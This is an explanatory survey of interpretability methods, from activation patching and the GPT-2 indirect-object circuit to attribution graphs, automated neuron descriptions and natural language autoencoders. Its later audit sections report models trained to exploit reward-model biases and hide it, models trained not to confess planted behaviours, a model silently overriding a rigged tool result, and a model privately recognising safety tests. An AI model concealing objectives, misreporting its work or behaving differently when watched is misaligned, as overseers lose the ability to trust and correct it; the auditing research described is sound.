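Even with a perfect description of every neuron or feature, researchers would still have to find out which parts helped to produce an answer and how those parts affected one another. A circuit is the set of components and connections that together produce a behaviour. In 2023 researchers mostly built circuits out of attention heads and whole MLP layers. These units are coarse, but the architecture fixes them in advance, so researchers could use them without first settling whether neurons or features were the right parts.

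### How researchers find a circuit

The search starts with a narrow task in which one next token is clearly right. The researcher then writes pairs of prompts that differ only in the detail that decides the answer, for example:

- Clean prompt: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary".
- Corrupted prompt: the same sentence with Mary as the giver, where the next word should be "John".

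The prompts have the same length and grammar, so any difference between the two runs should come from changing the giver. The logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", is a convenient measure of the model's answer because the subtraction cancels the effect of components that make all names more likely.

The next step is logit attribution, which splits the logit difference into the amounts that the components add to it directly.

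Activation patching, which Nikankin and colleagues used on arithmetic, also captures indirect effects. The researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt, replaces one activation with its value from the clean run, and lets the later layers recompute. The recovery ratio measures how much of the clean behaviour comes back:

$$R = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{corrupted}}}{d_{\text{clean}} - d_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

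Here $d$ is the logit difference. $R$ is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it restores the clean answer completely.

Suppose an invented model has three heads. Head A adds $a$ to the logit difference, and head C adds $c$. Head B takes A's output as input and adds $b = 2a$. On the clean prompt, $a$ and $c$ are both 1, so the logit difference is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. On the corrupted prompt, they are both −1, so the difference is −4.

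| Activation patched from the clean run | Logit difference | Recovery ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4 | 0 |
| A, but B still reads the corrupted value | −2 | 0.25 |
| A, and B recomputes | 2 | 0.75 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | −2 | 0.25 |
| A and C, and B recomputes | 4 | 1 |

Head A has a direct effect of 0.25 and a total effect of 0.75, because most of its influence passes through B. Logit attribution alone would rank A level with C and below B, although A has the largest total effect. The three direct effects add up to 1, but the total effects add up to 1.5 because B's contribution is counted under both A and B, so recovery ratios for separate components are not shares of a whole.

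Researchers can also patch in the other direction, putting corrupted activations into the clean run to see how far performance falls. The two directions can give different results. If either of two heads can produce the answer alone, restoring one of them recovers the answer in the corrupted run, but corrupting one of them doesn't change the answer in the clean run.

Finally, the researcher tests the whole candidate circuit, usually by replacing all activations outside it with their averages and checking whether the model still shows the behaviour.

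### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

The best-known circuit of this kind comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. GPT-2 small has 117 million parameters and 12 layers with 12 heads each. Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives something, and the model can find her by choosing the name that is not repeated. On 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

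The researchers took activations from sentences with three unrelated names, patched them into the model's run on ordinary sentences, and measured how far the logit difference fell. They patched one path at a time, a technique they call path patching, to isolate a head's direct effect on the logits or on another head. They worked backwards from the logits and found 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class of heads | Role in the example |
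|---|---|
| Previous token | Copy information about the first "John" to the position after it |
| Induction | At the second "John", use that information to locate the first |
| Duplicate token | At the second "John", look back to the first and copy its position |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | At the last token, steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | At the last token, copy "Mary" and raise its logit |
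| Negative name mover | At the last token, lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | Copy "Mary" when the ordinary name movers are switched off |

Researchers tested each role in separate experiments. The three name movers put an average of 59% of their attention on the right name. To check that these heads copy whatever they attend to, the researchers passed names directly through the heads' weights. The original name was among the five highest-scoring output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

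The name movers attend to Mary and not to John because of four other heads, called S-inhibition heads. A head's weight for an earlier position depends on the dot product of a query vector computed at the current position and a key vector computed at the earlier one. The S-inhibition heads change the name movers' queries so that the queries match the keys at John's positions less well. They pass on both the repeated name and the position where it first appeared, and the position has the larger effect.

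Wang and colleagues were surprised to find that switching off all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other "backup" heads took over the copying. They suspected that dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, had made the model robust to such losses, but they did not test this. Backup heads are a serious problem for patching in general, because a component may produce most of an effect in the ordinary run even if removing it changes little.

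The circuit alone kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. That sounds convincing, but a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came even closer to the full model, so this test cannot show that a circuit includes everything the model uses. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness. It removes the same set of heads, $K$, from both the circuit $C$ and the whole model $M$, and compares their average logit differences, $F$:

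$$\lvert F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K) \rvert$$

If the circuit contains every relevant part, this gap should be small for any choice of $K$. It was small when the researchers removed random heads or whole classes. But when they searched for sets that made the gap large, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit was still missing something. They also left the MLPs unexplained, although the model could not do the task without the ones after the first layer.

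The explanation did lead to a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name too should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle made GPT-2 small rate the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these failures without the circuit, and that their analysis did not cover how some heads behaved in these cases.

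### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (July 2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether the same techniques would work on Chinchilla, a model about 600 times larger. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads. They took their task from MMLU, a benchmark of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from school biology to accounting. Each prompt gave a question and four answers labelled A to D, and ended just before the letter of the right answer.

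To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to work out which answer is right and find its letter. The researchers could separate these abilities by scoring three sizes of Chinchilla in two ways.

| Parameters | Accuracy by letter | Accuracy by answer text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

Guessing would score 25%. The 7-billion-parameter model had some of the knowledge but could not use it to choose the correct letter. Tests with artificial questions confirmed this. These questions required no knowledge, just picking the option that matched a given token, yet only the largest model did better than chance. Lieberum and colleagues think the smaller models failed because multiple-choice questions are rare in training text, rather than because choosing a letter is inherently hard for a network.

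The researchers studied only the choice of letter, using six topics on which Chinchilla did particularly well. They calculated how much each component added to the logit of the right letter, compared with its average effect on all four letters. Of the model's 5,200 heads and MLP layers, 45 (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect. They then patched the activations of all 45 from one question into another with a different right letter. This was enough to recover most of the model's performance on the first question.

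Patching the components one at a time gave less clear results. The two with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. On questions where B was right, nearly all 45 components had negative total effects, as if they hurt the answer. The researchers could not explain this, though they suspected that backup behaviour was distorting the results.

One head in layer 24 had little direct effect but a large total effect. It belongs to a group called content gatherers, which attend to the text of the right answer and carry information about it to the last token. A second group, the correct-letter heads, use this information in their queries to attend to the matching letter, and they raise its logit. Other heads attended to all four letters about equally, or mostly to one fixed letter whatever the answer was. These heads cannot individually select the right answer, although they might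 do so in combination.

Lieberum and colleagues also tried to find out what information the correct-letter heads use, which earlier work on circuits had mostly neglected. They compressed the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without losing performance on ordinary questions. In this space, the keys for the four letters were at the corners of a tetrahedron, and the queries pointed towards the key of the right letter. They guessed that the directions stood for "first item in a list", "second item" and so on.

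The correct-letter heads in Chinchilla rely partly on a general representation of position in a list and partly on something specific to the letters A to D. Changing the punctuation between the answers made little difference. But when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random capitals such as O, E, B and P, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss, the measure of how badly the model predicts the right letter. With numbers as labels, Chinchilla did the task poorly and the correct-letter heads did not seem to contribute at all. Lieberum and colleagues expected the difference between the general and letter-specific parts to matter for adversarial inputs, such as a list labelled 1, 2, C, D.

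The study partly explained a large model and was published three months before the UK government described the field as having explained only a few behaviours in toy models. It explained the easier half of the task by showing that the content gatherers attend to the right answer's text, but it did not establish how the model picks out that text. The researchers speculated that the heads match a compressed version of the question against each answer, and they left the question of how the model retrieves knowledge to future work.

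Researchers would need that missing half to explain false statements and memorisation. When Chinchilla gives a wrong answer, the letter circuit may have correctly produced the letter of an answer that the model had wrongly selected earlier. The circuit would probably also look the same whether Chinchilla had worked out the answer or had seen the question in its training text.

### Attribution graphs

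Tracing these circuits took a great deal of manual work, and each one covered a single narrow task. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing almost any individual answer through much smaller units. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, first train a second network called a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder imitates a computation: it reads what goes into an MLP layer and predicts what comes out, using a small number of active features. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

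$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ holds the feature activations, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero.

Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases, on prompts that the original got right without being very confident. That is too unreliable for explaining a particular answer, so the researchers build a corrected version for each prompt. They fix the attention weights and scaling factors at their values from the original run, and add an error term for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. The corrected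 version matches the original's output exactly on that prompt by design, so the match is no evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

An attribution graph is a diagram of this corrected model at work on one prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the errors and the candidate outputs. An edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the value

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

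where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection on that prompt. The edges arriving at a feature add up to its input, so a researcher can follow the largest ones back from the output. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Automatic pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour, but it can still leave hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Researchers then group related features by hand.

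Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas promote features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". There is also a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model uses a shortcut alongside the two-step route. To test the two-step route in Claude itself, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a prompt about Oakland. Claude then answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the intermediate step affects the answer.

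Arora and colleagues found a similar circuit in Llama 3.1 8B using its ordinary MLP neurons, so the two steps are less likely to be an artefact of the transcoder. They suggest that neurons had done badly in earlier comparisons because researchers had used the output of the MLP layer, which mixes the contributions of all its neurons. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. When they also used a better attribution method, about 200 neurons were enough to explain almost all of the model's choice between singular and plural verbs, as in "The parents are".

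Other researchers can now use these methods on open models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library for producing the graphs, and *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) reports tests on models with up to 14 billion parameters. Ameisen and colleagues had tried to automate the manual grouping of features and found no method good enough, but *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes a simple system in which language models label and group them. So far it has been applied to one model and a limited set of tasks, and it ignores where in the prompt a feature is active and how the features influence one another.

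### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successful cases, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

Error nodes are one reason for the failures, because they have no incoming edges and the trace stops at them. Ameisen and colleagues examined Claude's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled letters and capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, and the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. The transcoder was trained on more ordinary text, so the method is probably weakest on adversarial inputs, where an explanation would be especially useful.

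The graphs also show only active features. If a model gives an answer because a feature that would normally prevent it has been switched off, that feature does not appear. Researchers had to compare prompts about known and unknown people to find such a circuit, which affects whether Claude declines to answer questions about unfamiliar names.

More worryingly, the graph may show steps that the model does not perform. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model whose real computation is known. The transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gave the same results, and the usual penalty for having many active features can encourage this. Interventions on the original model, like the one with California, are the main protection against such mistakes, but they are fairly coarse because researchers usually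 change whole groups of features and choose the layers where the change has the greatest effect. Ameisen and colleagues found that when they made the same small change in the original model and in the corrected replacement, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged considerably over many layers.

Because the attention weights are fixed, a graph also leaves out why the model attended to a particular token. It can show only that information moved from that token to another. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, where option B was 1945. The graph showed that Claude answered "B" because of the "B" in the prompt, but not how it had chosen B over A and C, so on this point the graph explained less than the Chinchilla study had.

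Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover attention. A head's score for a position is the dot product of a query and a key, and both depend on the features active at their positions. Leaving out constant and error terms, the score therefore splits into a sum over pairs of features:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i \sum_j f_i\, g_j \; d_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_j$$

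Here $f_i$ and $g_j$ are the activations of features at the current and the earlier position, $d_i$ and $d_j$ are their directions, and $W_{QK}$ is a matrix of the head. The largest terms show which pairs of features made the head attend to the earlier position.

For the question about the war, the important heads responded to "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B. The researchers could change Claude's answer by suppressing these features on option B and adding them to another option. The "correct answer" features seemed to depend on features for 1945 as the end of the war and on features for the question. This analysis went a step further back than the Chinchilla study, but error nodes hid the connections between the tokens, so the researchers still could not explain how Claude recognises 1945 as the right answer.

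Attribution graphs have had more success with simpler facts. When the 18-layer model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one path runs from the name to basketball and another from the word "sport" to sports in general. Ameisen and colleagues found that suppressing either path strongly affected the answer but affected the other path less.

Kamath and colleagues also asked Claude whether a banana is yellow. They expected it to retrieve the banana's colour and compare this with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence that it did. Instead, one set of heads attended to "banana" when the stated colour fitted, and another set when it did not. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in the input to these heads changed Claude's answer from yes to no. The same heads seemed to help check whether 18 + 5 is 23, again with no clear sign that Claude had first worked out the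 sum. If checking an answer and producing one are separate processes, a model could state something false that it would reject if asked whether it was true.

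## Describing internal activity and testing the description

After finding the parts that produce an answer, researchers have to describe what each part does. Labels such as "Texas feature" and "name mover" came from people who looked at what activated a component, or at what it added to the residual stream, and chose a phrase to fit. This is slow work for a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons, and the phrase may be wrong. In 2023 researchers began using language models to write the descriptions, which also gave them a way to score the results.

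### GPT-4 as the describer

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe every MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. For each neuron, the method has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads excerpts of text marked with the neuron's activation at each token, and writes a short description, such as "days of the week".
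2. GPT-4 then sees only the description and guesses the neuron's activation at each token of ten excerpts. Five are excerpts that strongly excite the neuron, and five are random.
3. The researchers calculate the correlation between the guessed and the real activations. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

OpenAI published the results for all 307,200 neurons in May 2023. More than 1,000 of GPT-4's descriptions scored at least 0.8, meaning they accounted for most of what strongly activates the neuron, but most of the neurons they described were not very interesting. The vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. The average score in layer 10 was 0.147, according to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a guide to the method. Scores rose when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised its descriptions, but people still wrote better ones. The method also did worse on larger models, possibly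 because later layers are harder to explain, suggesting it would struggle with GPT-4's own neurons.

The team also had GPT-4 describe random directions in layer 10, then adjusted each direction to raise its description's score. The average rose to 0.718. This could mean that directions are better units than neurons, but the procedure optimised the score itself, so a high score is not independent evidence that the model uses those directions.

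OpenAI acknowledged that the method describes what activates a neuron but not what the neuron does next. A neuron that activates on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences. The descriptions also record only correlations, so they could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text. OpenAI wrote that it had "a long way to go before these techniques can surface behaviors like dishonesty".

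### Descriptions that score well and are wrong

Even a perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the description "year 2000 and 2001". The excerpts with the strongest activations contain "2000", so the description fits them. The mistake will normally show up only if one of the five random excerpts happens to contain "2001". If a share $p$ of all excerpts contain it, the probability of that is

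$$1 - (1 - p)^5 \approx 5p$$

If "2001" occurs in one in a thousand excerpts, the test misses the mistake about 99.5% of the time. A test with equal numbers of "2000" and "2001" would reveal it.

In September 2023 Huang and colleagues ran this kind of test on 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. In their "observational mode", GPT-3.5 listed words and phrases that fitted each description, and the researchers checked whether the neuron fired on them. They also searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron did fire, and checked whether the description covered it. On average, the neurons failed to fire on 36% of the inputs that fitted their descriptions, and the descriptions missed 50% of the inputs on which the neurons fired.

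| Description | Neuron fired as described | Neuron did not fire, but should have | Neuron fired without a match in a sentence about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | "Wednesday" | "Thursday" | the Declaration of Independence |
| Four-digit years | "1959" | "2003" | revamping a website |
| Colour-related words | "violet" and "pink" | "magenta" | opening a bakery |

Among these 300 descriptions, GPT-4's original score did not predict accuracy (the correlation was −0.1), but the scores varied little because all of them were at least 0.8. EleutherAI, a research group, points out that the scoring also favours descriptions that are too broad. If a neuron responds to "stop" only in certain contexts, GPT-4 can predict that it fires on every "stop" and still get a high correlation.

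Ambiguous wording can also make a description hard to test. For example, it is unclear whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks. More than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions contain the phrase "related to", and "pizza and related food items" could mean all Italian food or only pizza toppings. Huang and colleagues suggest that explanations might be better written in a programming language.

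In their intervention mode, Huang and colleagues tested whether neurons had the effects that their descriptions implied. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron represents the year, replacing its activation with its value from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers tried such swaps on verb tenses, capital cities, unit conversions and number comparisons. For each task, they ranked the neurons by how well the relevant description had scored and swapped increasing shares of them.

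On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random, though descriptions about numbers did somewhat better. Neurons chosen because their activity most closely matched the relevant words worked far better in every case, so the layers contained neurons with the right effects that GPT-4's descriptions had failed to identify.

The neurons themselves were part of the problem. Huang and colleagues found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the answer as expected, although swapping whole layers did. Many neurons are polysemantic, and a concept may depend on hundreds of them, so a description can correctly state when a neuron fires without giving any control over the output. GPT-2 XL was also an old model by then. In 2026, Tigges and colleagues found that short descriptions predicted much of the activity of neurons in a recent Qwen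 model.

### When a successful intervention misleads

Interventions are better evidence than matching a description to activations, but they can mislead as well. Researchers often patch a single direction in a component's activations rather than the whole component, hoping to isolate one feature. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, patching from input A into input B gives

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\, v$$

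Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that patching a subspace of a model's activations can change its answer by opening a pathway that the model does not normally use. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden units. Their activations $(h_1, h_2, h_3)$ are $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$. The first unit is disconnected, meaning that it has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output, but it is dormant, meaning that it has the same value on every input. The third carries the input to the output. The table shows what happens when the input is 3 and a researcher patches in activations from an input of 5.

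| Patched direction | Hidden units after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 0, 3 | 3 |
| First unit | 5, 0, 3 | 3 |
| Second unit | 3, 0, 3 | 3 |
| Third unit | 3, 0, 5 | 5 |
| Equal mix of first and second units | 4, 1, 3 | 5 |

The last patch, which mixes the first and second units, works as well as patching the third unit, although neither of the mixed units carries the signal. The first unit differs between the two inputs, and because the patch moves both units together, that difference pushes the second unit to a value it never has in normal use.

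Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small, on the sentences about Mary and John. They used an optimisation method to find a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to record which name came first. Patching this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but patching the whole layer increased that preference by 8%. Removing the disconnected part of the direction cut its effect to 13.5%. Such directions are probably common, because at least three quarters of the layer's activation space has no effect on the output. The layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a stream with 768 dimensions.

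According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a reply by Wu and colleagues disputes that these directions are illusions and argues that such effects can still be meaningful. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in the three-unit network depend on the choice of axes, and that after a suitable rotation the "illusory" direction would be the one that carries the signal. They argue that such a rotation is harder to justify in a real transformer, because it would mix activations from different components.

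No simple check settles the matter. Comparing the effect of patching the direction with that of patching the whole component is useful but not conclusive. Makelov and colleagues used other methods to validate a direction in GPT-2 small's residual stream, and patching that direction also had a larger effect than patching the full stream, 140.7% against 123.6%. Confirming that the patch is small is not enough either. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that a learned intervention can open a dormant pathway without making the activations unusually large.

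*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found a related problem, that the layers where a model seems to store a fact are not necessarily the best place to change it. To trace a fact such as the Space Needle being in Seattle, researchers add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which in this case reduces the probability of "Seattle" from 0.92 to 0.001. They then restore the original activations a few layers at a time. The layers that bring the answer back seem to be where the model stores the fact.

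Hase and colleagues tested whether edits work better at the layers that tracing points to. They used 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and an editing method called ROME, which changes the weights of one MLP layer to make the model give a chosen false answer. At layer 6, the method's usual target, edits were slightly less successful when tracing had pointed to that layer (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, there was almost no correlation. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

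Those percentages exaggerate the contrast a little. ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods, models and datasets. Makelov and colleagues suggest that an edit of this kind is roughly equivalent to patching one direction, so it can work through a dormant pathway in a layer that does not store the fact. Correcting a model's false statement therefore does not show where the falsehood came from.

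### Four tests for an explanation

These failures suggest a standard for claims to have explained a behaviour. It has four tests:

1. Prediction: the explanation helps someone predict the model's behaviour on new inputs, beyond what they could guess from the text alone.
2. Intervention: changing the part named in the explanation changes the behaviour in the expected way, and changing comparable parts does not.
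3. Coverage: the explanation accounts for most instances of the behaviour, including ones that the researchers did not choose.
4. Blind discovery: the method finds a hidden flaw in a model when only the examiner knows what the flaw is.

Testing its predictions would have shown that the description "year 2000 and 2001" was wrong. The effect of intervening on one part of a model needs to be compared with the effect of intervening on other parts, because an intervention can activate dormant pathways. Coverage, the share of cases a method can explain, matters because published examples are usually successes. Attribution graphs, for example, gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of prompts. Blind discovery tests the method rather than a single explanation, and it guards against researchers finding what they expect.

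The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small does fairly well by this standard. Researchers used it to correctly predict new errors, and interventions on its heads mostly worked as expected. But nobody used it to find an unknown flaw, and its coverage was incomplete, since removing certain sets of heads affected the circuit and the full model very differently.

### Blind audits

In the best-known blind test, in 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue a hidden objective, which was to get high scores from the reward model, the system that rates a model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. The documents listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate and lower scores to answers that advise seeing a doctor. Further training taught the model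 to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it.

It is less clear how much of this success was due to interpretability. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, say that it depended crucially on access to the training data. When researchers later gave the task to AI agents, the agents succeeded with the help of a sparse autoencoder trained on data that included the invented documents, but failed with one trained on other data. The first autoencoder may have mainly helped the agents search for incriminating documents.

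In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made this kind of test larger and repeatable. They built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or a secret political loyalty, and trained the models not to confess. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses. The scoring was generous, since one correct guess made the run a success.

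The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The best extra tool used a second model to write many varied openings for the target to continue. It raised the success rate to 58.0% without looking inside the target. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit, and steering the target towards honesty reduced the success rate to 22.3%. Tools that read or changed activations helped with some of the easier targets, raising success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average.

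Some tools produced useful evidence, but the investigator used them too rarely, could not separate the evidence from noise, or did not form a hypothesis from what it saw. A better investigator might learn more from the same tools. A more basic limit of these audits is that all the flaws came from deliberate training on a narrow behaviour, which may leave clearer traces than a flaw that develops by itself.

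### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that turns an activation directly into a few short paragraphs of English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call it a natural language autoencoder. It has two modules, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation and writes a description of it. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training minimises the average error:

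$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

Here $h$ is the activation, scaled to length 1, $z$ is the text that the verbalizer writes for it, and $R(z)$ is the reconstruction.

Untrained copies produce nonsense, so the researchers first train both modules on examples. They have Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and write what a language model would be "thinking about" where each passage stops. The verbalizer learns to produce these texts from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse. After this stage, the reconstructions account for about 30–40% of the variance in the activations.

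In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation and receives a higher reward for those that allow a more accurate reconstruction. The reward does not require the descriptions to be true. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions, and a penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from its starting style. By the end of training, the reconstructions account for 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

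### What the method found in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used these autoencoders in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the answer was in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the prompt gave any plausible hint, such as the word "vodka". The auditors therefore suspected that in some training examples someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language, and when they searched for such examples they found them.

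In another case, Opus 4.6 was supposed to use a tool to solve a sum whose answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer. An attribution graph supported this account. In the graph, "ends in 91" features from the earlier calculation outweighed an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's output. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it was registering the discrepancy rather than planning to deceive.

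The descriptions also suggested that Opus 4.6 often recognised safety tests without saying so. The researchers examined the descriptions for 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its own words. They also flagged two of the 50 ordinary coding sessions used for comparison, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

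Nobody can observe directly whether a model recognises a test, so the researchers checked whether their measure of recognition changed when it should. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations they tried, although several of the differences were within the noise. Steering the model towards or away from a representation of being in a test changed the measure in the expected direction on all six evaluations. The measure is therefore useful for comparisons, but a low value does not show that the model rarely recognises tests. In a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly said it suspected a test.

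The researchers also tested whether the descriptions referred to something that affects the output. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally completed with a line ending in "rabbit". They changed the description's theme from rabbits to mice, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation. The new line ended in "mouse" or "house" roughly half the time, but some of the results were garbled. Replacing the activation with the reconstruction from the edited text did not change the rhyme.

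Anthropic ran a blind test on the same model that secretly tried to please reward models. Agents with a natural language autoencoder sometimes found the root cause without seeing any training data, a hard version of the test in which earlier tools had not reliably succeeded. They succeeded in 12–15% of audits, compared with less than 3% for agents without one, according to the website Noqta.

### Readable and unfaithful

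These descriptions often contain false statements. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) discusses an example in which the text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description contained "Kristopher Ellis" and two other wrong names. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge the problem and advise readers to trust general themes over details, and to give more weight to claims that recur across several tokens. For Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about a text's theme were correct, compared with only 24% of claims about details.

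Lek and colleagues examined the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. For each autoencoder, more than 75% of the claims in the descriptions were not supported by the text. Even so, a second model that saw only a description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time. When Lek and colleagues trained their own autoencoders, false claims and bad writing increased as reconstruction improved, whereas Anthropic had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat.

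Training rewards only reconstruction of the activation, so a description can be informative but false. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction tests whether a text contains enough information to identify an activation, not whether it describes the activation correctly.

Zhang and Turner (2026) showed in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* that false descriptions can still capture much of a small Qwen model's internal activity. They had Claude write false statements for the first stage of the autoencoder's training, then continued training as usual. The resulting descriptions were 99.3% implausible but accounted for 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for an autoencoder trained normally. This may partly be because even the false descriptions usually quoted the last token correctly, and other experiments suggest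 that the paragraph about that token contributes most to the reconstruction. The normal autoencoder also made few plausible claims, and their share fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. These exact rates may not carry over to larger models, since the Qwen model was small and Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 was much more accurate.

An auditor usually has to choose between two similar accounts of the same activation, for example that the model noticed an error or that it ignored it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether the reconstructor could be used to make this choice. This method selected the true account over accounts of unrelated activations in all 320 comparisons, but over a rival account with one false claim only 60.2% of the time. With 35 comparisons of the second kind and a standard error of 6.7 points, that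 is not clearly better than guessing. The false claims were about the text, so the right answer was known. Claims about what the model intends are probably harder to judge.

The verbalizer may also report what it knows or can guess itself. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) studied two earlier methods that put activations into words. On average, a model that saw only the input text matched or beat both methods on standard tests, such as naming a country's currency. The verbalizer used its own knowledge to make up answers when it knew facts that the model under study did not. A natural language autoencoder reduces this risk by starting from a copy of the model under study, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the verbalizer could still infer things that the activation does not contain.

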